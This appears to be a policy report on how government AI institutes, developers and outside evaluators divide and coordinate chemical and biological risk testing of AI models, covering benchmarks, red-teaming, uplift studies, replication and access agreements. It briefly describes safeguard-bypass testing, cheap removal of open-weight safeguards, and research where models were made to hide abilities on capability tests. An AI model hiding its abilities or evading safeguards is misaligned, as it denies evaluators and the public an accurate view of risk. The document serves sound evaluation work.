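# How Government AI Institutes Work with Developers and Outside Evaluators on Chemical and Biological Risk

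## What is tested, by whom, and why it needs coordination

A chem-bio evaluation tests how far an AI model could help someone cause harm with chemical or biological agents. The companies that build the largest models run these tests before they release a new model. Government institutes also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a testing centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Outside evaluators run them as well. These are non-profits, commercial firms and university groups that neither built the model nor belong to a government. The European Union's AI Office supervises the same companies under EU law. All of these bodies are new to the work and are still settling who does which part.

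### The worry, and how good the evidence is

A model could give a beginner know-how that normally takes years of training, and it could help a trained scientist through steps that used to be slow or out of reach. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that general-purpose AI systems can already supply detailed information relevant to chemical and biological weapons, troubleshoot laboratory procedures and tailor their advice to the person asking. They cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That result matters because troubleshooting draws on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn only by working in a lab.

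They are much less sure what this means for actual risk. Someone who wants to build a weapon still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts argue that those obstacles remain a serious challenge for novices. Others dispute whether novices are the right people to worry about, since a model may be more useful to someone who already has expertise. Chemical risks have had less testing than biological ones.

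In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards, meaning refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep a model from giving harmful help. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous, but acted because they could not rule it out. Google DeepMind acted because of an early-warning alert in its own testing.

Specialists disagree about how reassuring the remaining obstacles are. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the non-profit RAND, describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, are less reassured. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only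 foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the paper is about skill, while Guerra's barriers also include materials and motive, which even good advice cannot supply. But they lead to different priorities for testing, and neither can be settled by asking a model questions.

### Four kinds of test

A harmless laboratory skill, growing baker's yeast in a flask, is enough to show how the four main kinds of test differ.

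A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A yeast benchmark might have 200 written questions about why a culture has stopped growing, each with a marking guide. Testers can put the same questions to many models and compare the scores more easily than with any other kind of test. AISI (2024) gave five publicly available models more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology, and gave the same kind of questions to human experts, who had web search and up to an hour for each. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. An automated grader marked the answers, and it almost never passed one that human graders had failed. It was less reliable on partly correct answers, where its agreement with human graders was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.8 between human graders.

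Those models are long out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that newer ones match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of this type. Testers cannot use a test that every model passes to identify which model is more worrying. Benchmarks also never resembled real use, because nobody plans an experiment by answering 200 separate questions.

Expert red-teaming comes closer. A specialist talks with the model in open conversation and tries to get as much out of it as possible. In the yeast case, a microbiologist might spend a day trying to get a complete experimental plan, pressing wherever an answer is vague. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a useful guide to the method that staff at the UK's AISI wrote in its first year, distinguishes between probing a model on the defined steps of a scenario and giving it only a broad goal to see how far it gets. Both approaches test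 a model in depth, but expert time is expensive, so testers cover fewer areas than a benchmark does and usually try each scenario only once. One session cannot show how often a model would do the same thing again.

It also depends on the expert noticing errors in answers that sound confident. Guerra, who was once on a small federal red team, recalls models answering fluently, creatively and with a lot of confidence. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examines transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study by the research group Active Site and finds that the models frequently gave participants incorrect advice.

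That study was of the third kind, an uplift study, which measures by experiment how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Researchers might recruit 100 people who have never grown yeast, randomly assign half to use a model as well as the internet and half to use only the internet, and count the healthy cultures in each group. Some studies take place at the bench and others entirely on a computer. A February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at the company Scale AI, and colleagues at SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley reported a computer-based study. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it started from the complaint that, despite rising benchmark scores, it was unclear whether novices gain anything.

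An uplift study is the only one of the four that measures how a model changes what a person can do, and it takes the longest. Samples are often small. Models improve while researchers are still analysing the data, so a finding of no effect may apply to a system that few people still use. Testers at the UK institute therefore wanted to use uplift studies partly as a reference point. Once a study has shown what level of ability matters, testers can use cheaper automated tests to detect when a model reaches it.

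A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections hold. The other kinds of test measure what a model can do, and testers often run them on a version without its protections. If a developer had trained a model to refuse all questions about yeast, testers would count how often determined users got an answer anyway. They would also check whether the answers were any good, as the UK institute did in 2024, since a wrong answer may do less harm. All the models in that exercise were highly vulnerable to basic attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards have improved since then but remain imperfect.

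A good result here covers only the attacks that testers thought to try, and only a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards from several such models was cheap and easy.

The names for these tests are not fully standardized. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, treats refusal tests as one type of benchmark and lists safeguard evaluation as a subject of testing, alongside scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and the automation of laboratory work. It describes red-teaming as focusing particularly on safeguards, while staff at the UK institute used red-teaming for both abilities and safeguards. So when a developer and an institute both report that they "red-teamed" a model, they may have done different things.

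In its first year, the UK institute outlined a plan to run the tests in stages. Automated tests would come first because they take only a few days. A surprising score would lead to one or two weeks of manual work with some expert red-teaming, and a serious finding there would justify several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The plan works only if the quicker tests reliably predict the results of the slower ones. The institute's staff said whether they do is an open scientific question.

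### What moves a score up or down

Two competent teams can run the same kind of test on the same model and get different numbers. Four choices explain much of the difference.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Staff at the UK institute list several methods: rewriting prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on the subject, getting past its safeguards, and adding software that lets it search the web or check its own work. Testers who put in too little effort will underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do. They can also overestimate the model by tuning it on the same tasks they use to score it, so the institute keeps the two sets separate. Its staff admitted that they had a long way to go before they could claim to bring out the most a model can do.

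The baseline is whatever testers compare the model with, such as an earlier model, a group of experts, or novices with a search engine. The choice affects how capable a model appears, because the same model may match experts and beat novices. When the baseline is a group of people, seemingly minor details also matter a good deal, including whether they had internet access, how long they had, and whether anyone paid them to try hard.

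Testing a dangerous procedure directly would be unsafe and could break national law or the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Researchers therefore use a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or making a common medicine. Someone who knows the dangerous procedure well has to judge how similar the skills are.

Finally, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a "High" capability level, Anthropic has numbered AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Each company wrote its own definitions, so the same finding might not trigger the same response at all three. The UK institute's staff wanted testers to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, and they saw setting thresholds as partly a job for governments.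 At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU had agreed that governments have a role in setting them.

### What each party has

Developers can test a model during training, switch off its safeguards and examine its internal workings, and their engineers know best which prompts and tools suit it. They also have an interest in the outcome, since a bad result can delay a product. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. That fairly describes much of what the public gets to read, but "entirely" is too strong because two governments also test models.

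Government institutes do not sell the models they test, and they can draw on secret information about who might misuse them and how. In 2024 the UK institute was working with government experts to assess the abilities that matter most to national security. The US centre is in a similar position. In May 2026, when it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

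The institutes can also bring competing developers together. NIST runs a consortium of about 280 organisations, and one of its six task groups covers chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium's value is hard to judge because NIST has not published its meetings or results. A more concrete example is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government set up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in November 2026. One of the lab's two purposes is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

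Security agencies and national laboratories have most of the secret intelligence on hostile groups and states, as well as most of the weapons specialists and the buildings approved for secret work. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre's page on the NIST website, describes the centre as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the intelligence community and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The Energy Department oversees most of the national laboratories. The centre also convenes TRAINS, a taskforce of experts from these agencies, and the centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

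The non-profits have subject specialists who can work for several clients and publish openly. SecureBio employs laboratory biologists and has built benchmarks of practical laboratory knowledge. RAND, an older policy research organisation, has run red-team studies of biological attack planning and tests open-weight models, which no developer controls after release. Commercial firms such as Scale AI, whose main business is supplying data and tests to AI developers, know how to recruit and manage large numbers of participants and graders. University groups have experience running controlled trials on people and are used to peer review. Zhang's study needed a firm, a non-profit and two universities.

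### Three government bodies

The UK institute dates its work from November 2023, when the first international AI safety summit was held at Bletchley Park. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025.

The Biden administration created the US centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). In June 2025 NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with companies, its testing and its work with other agencies. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less the same.

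On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The American body is therefore called AISI, CAISI or CAISSI depending on the year of the document, and AISI can also mean the British body, so readers have to check the date and the country.

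The European Commission established the EU AI Office within its own administration in early 2024. The British and American bodies test models by agreement with developers, whereas the EU office is backed by law. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and it allows the Commission to enforce them from August 2026.

### Why the work needs coordinating

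Developers, government agencies and universities each lack something they need to test these risks. A developer can give full access to its model but does not know what the intelligence services know. An agency that knows which abilities would help a particular group cannot share that list with a private laboratory, and without the developer's help it may test a model that is performing below its full ability. A university can run a sound trial but needs a version of the model that the public cannot get. Guerra says that even with everyone's cooperation, the risk is really hard to test from beginning to end, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Somebody has to make sure that these tests together cover the whole path and do not all measure the same easy part.

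They also need many of the same people. Specialists write the questions and marking guides, check the automated grader, take the test to set the human baseline, do the red-teaming, and judge whether a proxy task is close enough to the real one. Someone who wrote a question cannot fairly answer it for the baseline, so one benchmark may need two groups of experts. In the UK institute's 2024 exercise, the "PhD-level" baseline came from a very small group. Two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each question in advanced chemistry and laboratory automation, and 11 divided the advanced biology questions among them.

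Employers compete for such people. Guerra moved from federal red-teaming to RAND, and Zhang left Scale AI for OpenAI a few months after his paper appeared. These are only two examples, but they show a government, a non-profit, a firm and a developer employing people with the same skills.

Test results are also difficult to compare. Suppose two teams test whether the same model helps people work with yeast. The first switches off the safeguards, spends two weeks on elicitation and compares beginners who have the model with beginners who have only a search engine. It reports a large gain. The second spends two days with the public version, uses trained microbiologists and reports no gain. Both may be right, because they measured different things, but anyone who sees only the headline results will think they disagree about the model. Real reports often leave out the details needed to explain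 such differences. Bengio and colleagues found that testers publish their chemical and biological results at varying levels of detail, or withhold them altogether because they are too sensitive.

The UK and US institutes began working together early. They signed a memorandum of understanding and, in 2024, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Since then, the number of testers has grown faster than agreement about their roles. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are also being encouraged to build their own evaluation teams and hire outside ones.

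## Dividing the testing work and deciding what to repeat

Koepke's question is hard to answer for government testing as a whole because each test involves several jobs, which different organisations can do. Someone has to decide which danger to look for, write the questions or design the experiment, run the test on a model and judge the result. An arrangement that works for a list of biology questions may work badly for a trial with human volunteers.

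### Who should build a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues that grew out of a workshop, offers the most detailed proposal. Its 15 authors include Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and people from SecureBio and the UK institute. The memo focuses mainly on who should build a test, rather than who should run it, and compares four approaches.

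| Who builds the test | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute, from start to finish | Protects secrets, can use classified information, independent of developers | Takes a lot of resources and does little to build up outside testers |
| A government institute together with hired experts | Adds specialist knowledge, can still use classified information, easier to oversee | Takes a lot of resources, plus the effort of coordinating |
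| An outside group with a grant from an institute, a foundation or a company | Room for experimental methods, several groups can replicate each other's work, more testers over time | Less quality control and less public accountability |
| The developer itself, by choice or by law | High expertise at a reasonable cost | Conflict of interest and less outside oversight |

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest two steps for choosing who should build a test. The first is to work out who could build it. That depends on expertise in the hazard and in testing methods, whether the work needs secret information, how much access to a model it needs, and money. The second is to pick the most suitable of these candidates. An urgent test should go to whoever can build it fastest. If a failure could do great harm to the public, independence matters more and a government body should take a larger part.

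An organisation with an interest in the result can still be a reasonable choice to run a test if somebody else can check its work. A public body could read a company's benchmark and marking guide and see fairly quickly whether they make sense, but it would have a harder time judging weeks of improvised prompting.

Outside evaluators can also have a conflict of interest, since those that depend on contracts from AI companies have a reason to keep them happy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, includes the rule that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The rule is sensible but has a significant drawback in such a small field, because every group that helps a developer build its tests becomes unavailable to check them. Some workshop participants also wanted developers to supply the basic account of how their model could cause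 harm, and outsiders to validate, challenge or extend it with information of their own.

Building and running a test are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Builders have to develop some methods, such as prompting a model by hand to get its best performance, on the model itself, so they need almost as much access as the people who run the test. And whoever interprets a score needs to know a good deal about how the test was built.

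### The approaches applied to three tests

A general biology benchmark, with questions about reading research data or working out why an experiment failed, is well suited to a grant to an outside group. Biologists have to write the questions, but they need no secret information or special version of any model, since the same questions work on all models. Other biologists can check the result. A government institute that wrote its own set from scratch would mostly be wasting its specialists' time. In 2024, the US centre instead used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical biological research, whose creators had already collected answers from human experts for comparison. However, public questions can end up in a model's training data, which inflates its scores.

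Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes and related public bodies should themselves build the test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The work requires rare skills, deep access to the model and possibly classified information. Some people in private firms have security clearance and could help with parts of it, but not with the most sensitive material.

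The paper also warns against overestimating how much of this work needs a clearance. Testers can learn a lot about biological risk from how well a model explains laboratory methods and finds mistakes in them, and none of that is secret. The warning seems important because very few people are in a position to notice when a secret test is wrong. The obvious people to check it work for other government bodies with the same clearances, and there may be only one or two such bodies.

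Laboratory uplift studies are an awkward case when dividing the testing work. Thurnherr and colleagues consider uplift studies that test whether a model could help someone towards a biological weapon using information that is already public. Nothing in such a study has to be classified, and the researchers need no unusual access unless the developer plans to release the model for anyone to download. Because a model might help in many uncertain ways, Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to fund several outside groups, and perhaps also to require companies to build tests that others can verify.

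Their choice of outside groups is convincing, since universities and non-profits already know how to run trials on people. They are much less convincing when they expect such studies to be fairly cheap because no long technical development is involved. That may be true of a study in which volunteers sit at a computer, but a laboratory study also needs money for bench space, materials, supervision and the volunteers' time over a longer period. If laboratory studies are expensive, giving small grants to many groups will produce many studies too small to settle anything.

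### Where the work overlaps

Several test sets use different questions to measure much the same troubleshooting skill. LAB-Bench has 108 questions on understanding and correcting laboratory protocols, and the virology test on which o3 outperformed most experts also covers troubleshooting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes Shanghai AI Lab's own test of whether models can find errors in biological protocols, along with separate tests of hazardous knowledge in biology and in chemistry. Outsiders cannot tell how closely the private test sets resemble these, or each other.

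Several bodies also test the same companies' models. On 5 May, SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reported that the three companies would share unreleased models with the US centre, which would concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On the same day, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes evaluating high-risk capabilities. Two governments may therefore test the same Microsoft model for similar risks, in addition to Microsoft's own tests and those of any outside evaluator it hires.

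All of this work depends on a small group of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most advanced AI, and says the specialised organisations are in the United States and the United Kingdom. That figure covers every kind of risk, so the number who know chemistry or biology well enough to judge a dangerous answer must be much smaller, and there is no published count of them.

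There is also no published figure for the total cost of duplicated chem-bio testing or for the number of days it adds before a release. The available information gives only a rough sense of scale.

Specialist time is probably the tightest constraint. At the UK institute's 2024 limit of an hour per question, getting one expert answer to each of 600 questions could take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. Writing marking guides and checking grades would take additional time. A second institute that builds a similar set from scratch would need that much specialist time again, possibly from the same people.

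Computing costs also limit which tests can be repeated. In the joint US–UK test of OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the American testers asked the model each of 33 questions on molecular cloning 20 times and took its most frequent answer. They did not do this for a set of 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences, because collecting 12,000 answers from every model they tested, compared with 660 for the smaller set, would have cost too much.

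If two institutes went through the UK institute's staged plan one after the other, the developer would wait twice as long, and a single round could already take several weeks. If they work at the same time, the developer waits no longer, but both need its engineers and the same outside specialists in the same weeks. Both reports on the 2024 joint tests mention only "a limited period of access" before release, and the institutes said in each that a longer period would have allowed firmer conclusions. A second team that spends a week repeating easy questions therefore uses up scarce testing time.

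### Why repeat a test at all

The main reason to repeat tests is that testers make mistakes. In their joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe running trial versions of their tests, reading the results by hand and fixing problems before running everything in full. They still found a few bugs in the tasks afterwards. Both teams were careful and followed a standard procedure, and there is no reason to think that other teams do better.

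Repeating tests also protects against conflicts of interest. A developer may choose tests that its model does well on, or interpret a borderline result favorably. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which people prompted or trained models to hide particular abilities or to reach a chosen score on a capability test. An independent team with questions the developer has never seen would make these biases harder to sustain.

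*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two arguments for third-party testing besides independence. Outsiders are more diverse than a developer's staff, and there are far more of them, with thousands of people willing to take part. The argument from numbers is weaker for chemical and biological risk than for most AI risks, because the testing requires expertise, such as in virology, that willing participants may not have.

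Developers have promised little replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies partly on whether third parties repeat their evaluations. One policy, which uses Google DeepMind's term "Critical Capability Levels", scored 10% on that criterion. It allowed for extra outside evaluators where the company needed their expertise, but did not mention having anyone repeat the company's tests.

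A second test helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The following example uses hypothetical numbers to show the size of the effect.

Suppose a test misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. Out of 100 models that have the capability, it wrongly clears 20. A second team now tests the same models with its own questions, experts and methods, and its errors have nothing to do with the first team's. It also misses 20% of those 20 models, which leaves 4 that both teams have cleared:

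0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%.

Now suppose the second team reuses the first team's questions. It will tend to go wrong in the same places. Say it misses 80% of what the first team missed:

0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, or 16%.

The second team may have worked just as hard in both cases, but it caught 16 of the 20 models the first team had missed when it used its own questions and only 4 when it used borrowed ones. If the first team had instead spent the extra money improving its own test until it missed only 10%, the result would have been better than adding the borrowed test but worse than adding the independent one.

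Extra tests also increase the chance of a false alarm. If each of two independent tests wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one of them will flag it 19% of the time. When the tests disagree, someone has to find out which is right, and the release of a harmless model may be delayed until they do.

Real pairs of tests probably fall somewhere between the two cases, and they can share errors even when their questions differ. In the o1 exercise, both institutes received an early version of the model that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their own software to cope, but warned that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. The American testers also built some of their cyber tests on Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Sharing it is sensible, but a bug in Inspect could then affect both teams.

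Testers should share whatever is expensive and easy to check, such as software, human baselines and general question sets. They should work separately on the parts where a hidden mistake could change the conclusion, usually the hardest questions, the choice of experts and the effort to get the best out of the model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper by France's institute for AI evaluation, which says that evaluators with limited resources should first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. They should then test in stages, much as the UK institute planned to. Because the work should inform a decision, a second look at a test that a developer used to rule out the need for stronger safeguards is worthwhile, but a third run of a benchmark that every recent model passes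 is not.

### Joint tests between governments

Under their April 2024 memorandum, the UK and US institutes published results from two joint tests that year, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and o1 in December. Both tests covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, but not chemistry. The Claude test also looked at safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI's joint work on Claude consisted of what they called "separate but complementary tests". Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed their methods and how to interpret the findings. The arithmetic above supports a similar arrangement.

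The public saw only half of the biology testing. The American testers used five of LAB-Bench's eight question sets. Without extra tools, Claude scored well below human experts on every set except one about reading tables from research papers. When it could use software for working with DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on the sequence questions. Similarly, o1 was roughly level with experts on tables and behind them on the other sets, although it matched their score on molecular cloning when the testers took its most frequent answer over 20 tries.

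The UK institute published none of its biology findings in either case, possibly because it judged them too sensitive. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the two institutes agreed, or whether the British tests caught something that LAB-Bench had missed. The developers had more information, because both institutes shared their first findings with them before release. Neither report includes a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

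In the o1 report, the American testers said they remained uncertain how the biology scores related to real-world risk, and suggested laboratory uplift studies as a better guide. When they turned 200 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, most models did worse, which suggests that the models had got some of the original answers by elimination.

These tests and the models they covered are now dated. UK AISI's list of its work up to October 2026 includes only one later joint evaluation with the US centre, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two bodies published it a week after the model came out, which shows that they can still work together quickly, but it covered only cybersecurity. If they have run joint chem-bio tests since 2024, they have not announced them.

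A wider group of governments also tests models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and includes institutes from nine countries and the EU. It held its first exercise in San Francisco in November 2024. In the second, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, was about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One part covered cybersecurity and the other covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, according to the European Commission, whose AI Office took part.

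Neither exercise was meant to test chemical or biological ability. Smaller partnerships have also chosen other subjects. For example, Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested whether agents leak confidential data.

One likely explanation is that members of a joint exercise have to show each other their questions. This is easy when the subject is fraud or language, but for weapons it means sending sensitive material to ten governments with different secrecy rules. Canada's institute, which otherwise argues for as much openness as possible between evaluators, would withhold datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, according to UK AISI. The network has probably done more for chem-bio evaluation through its general guidance on methods than through its exercises. Two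 or three governments that already share secrets seem a more realistic group for the tests themselves.

### Shared studies and borrowed results

Uplift studies are the best candidates for joint funding, because they are slow and several organisations want the results. Two studies with 50 volunteers each can easily reach opposite conclusions by chance. One study with 100 has about 30% less random error than either. Combining the two small studies would achieve the same if their designs matched closely. The risk of a joint study is that everyone depends on one design, so if the harmless task is a poor stand-in for the dangerous one, all the funders have made the same mistake. They could guard against this by having people outside the project criticise the design before the study starts, which costs far less than a second trial.

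Joint funding arrangements already exist, although they have mostly supported work on other subjects. The UK institute's Alignment Project has brought in several partners and raised £27 million for research on whether AI systems do what people intend, with 60 projects in its first group. The Frontier Model Forum runs an AI Safety Fund that pays for independent research. A fund for uplift studies could work the same way, provided the companies that pay cannot choose the result.

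Sharing takes the least work when one body relies on another's results and runs no tests of its own. Many governments have little choice but to do this. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), researchers assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with advanced AI and found most of them weaker in safety evaluation than in setting up institutions. The researchers call for coordinated evaluations that produce evidence others can compare and review. Thurnherr and colleagues imagine a clearer division of labour, in which institutes in countries with leading AI companies run the most critical tests on behalf of institutes elsewhere.

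An institute that wants to use another's test result needs the details of method that published reports often leave out, and would ideally rerun a small sample of the tests. Institutes that cannot see the UK's unpublished biology results from 2024 cannot use them. There is also a limit to how far governments should specialise. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a government institute could become a single point of failure if its budget fell, and the same would be true of an institute that a dozen other countries relied on.

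### Tests that companies share

Developers can also swap tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) gives three reasons for such arrangements: another company's tests may reveal blind spots, standard tests make results more consistent, and sharing methods avoids duplicated work. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025, but Felstead found very little public detail about how it works.

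As an outside evaluator, a rival developer has skills and computers that most others lack, and it has no reason to be lenient. But competition gives it a reason to be too harsh, so other people should be able to check its findings.

The obstacle companies mention most is competition law (antitrust law in the US), which prohibits rivals from fixing prices, dividing up markets or agreeing to produce less. Felstead examines each of these, along with the exchange of commercially sensitive information, as a possible objection to cooperation on safety. Exchanging a set of biology questions seems unlikely to count as any of them. Exchanging results is riskier, because an unreleased model's scores give competitors information about a future product. Felstead also lists agreements to stop development when a model crosses some threshold, and these come closest to agreements to produce less.

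Uncertainty about antitrust law may do more harm than the law itself. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers are a central reason the companies do not cooperate more. It is hard to know how much of this to believe, since legal risk is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather keep its tests private. But Anthropic did ask the US government for guidance on the issue in 2024. Then, late that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission made the rules less clear by withdrawing their guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors.

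The two agencies are now working on a replacement. They asked for public comments in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026) reported. CEI, a free-market advocacy group, responded by asking for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, meaning a promise that defined kinds of cooperation will not count as a breach. An article in Lawfare proposes that Congress copy the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. More modestly, it also suggests that the agencies say they will judge honest safety research under the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as illegal from the start.

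Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, also introduced a bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026, and a House version followed the same day. The bill would let companies share threat information and assistance on defined security risks, according to the *One Pager* from Senator Schiff's office (2026). Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and they would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct would remain illegal. The American Institute of Physics page on the bill (AIP, 2026) lists no step after its introduction.

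Even if the bill passes, it may not do much for routine testing. It covers risks such as adversaries turning American models into weapons, which would presumably include a foreign group seeking help with a biological weapon. It is less clear that two companies could rely on it to run the same benchmark on every new model without a particular threat in mind. Until the rules are clearer, companies can get some of the same benefit through a government institute, which can put the same questions to both companies' models and give each company only its own scores.

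## Agreeing model access with AI developers

An institute can only test rival companies' models with the same questions if those companies give it access. Companies in the UK and the US give access voluntarily, so each institute has to negotiate with them. The two sides have to agree on which version of a model the testers get, how long before release they get it, whether its safeguards are on, and how much of its reasoning and internal workings they can see. They also have to agree on who sees the results, who can publish them, and what happens if the testers find something serious.

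### What governments have agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the US centre in 2024. These covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The centre later renegotiated them to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. When the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, a spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

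The agreements let the government test models before and after release. CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by then but did not break them down by subject, so outsiders don't know how many dealt with chemistry or biology.

Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. Their part in classified testing may be the most valuable feature of the arrangement for chem-bio evaluation, because a weapons specialist can ask a model about a scenario that intelligence agencies take seriously without revealing that scenario to the company. However, the developer may learn that its model gave dangerous help but not exactly what the help was, which makes the problem harder to fix.

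A company that signs an agreement with CAISI, a small office inside NIST, is therefore showing its model to a much wider group of officials. Safety is not the only purpose, since CAISI said the agreements would also give the government a clear understanding of international AI competition.

The centre's announcement leaves out most of the terms that determine how useful the access is. It doesn't specify a minimum testing period, which models a company must submit, who can publish the results or what happens after a dangerous finding. Developers "frequently" supply model versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which sounds more like a common practice than a duty.

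A separate federal document is even harder to assess. On 3 August 2026, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the text, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stanciuc reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) that the framework is for testing hacking ability, so it may add nothing on chemical and biological risk.

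The UK institute also depends on voluntary agreements, but it has been more open about what it wants from them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the access that the institute's staff thought good testing needed in 2024. They offered the list to start a conversation rather than as firm recommendations.

### Agreements with outside evaluators

Companies' agreements with outside evaluators are now easier to study than their agreements with governments. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI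 named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators.

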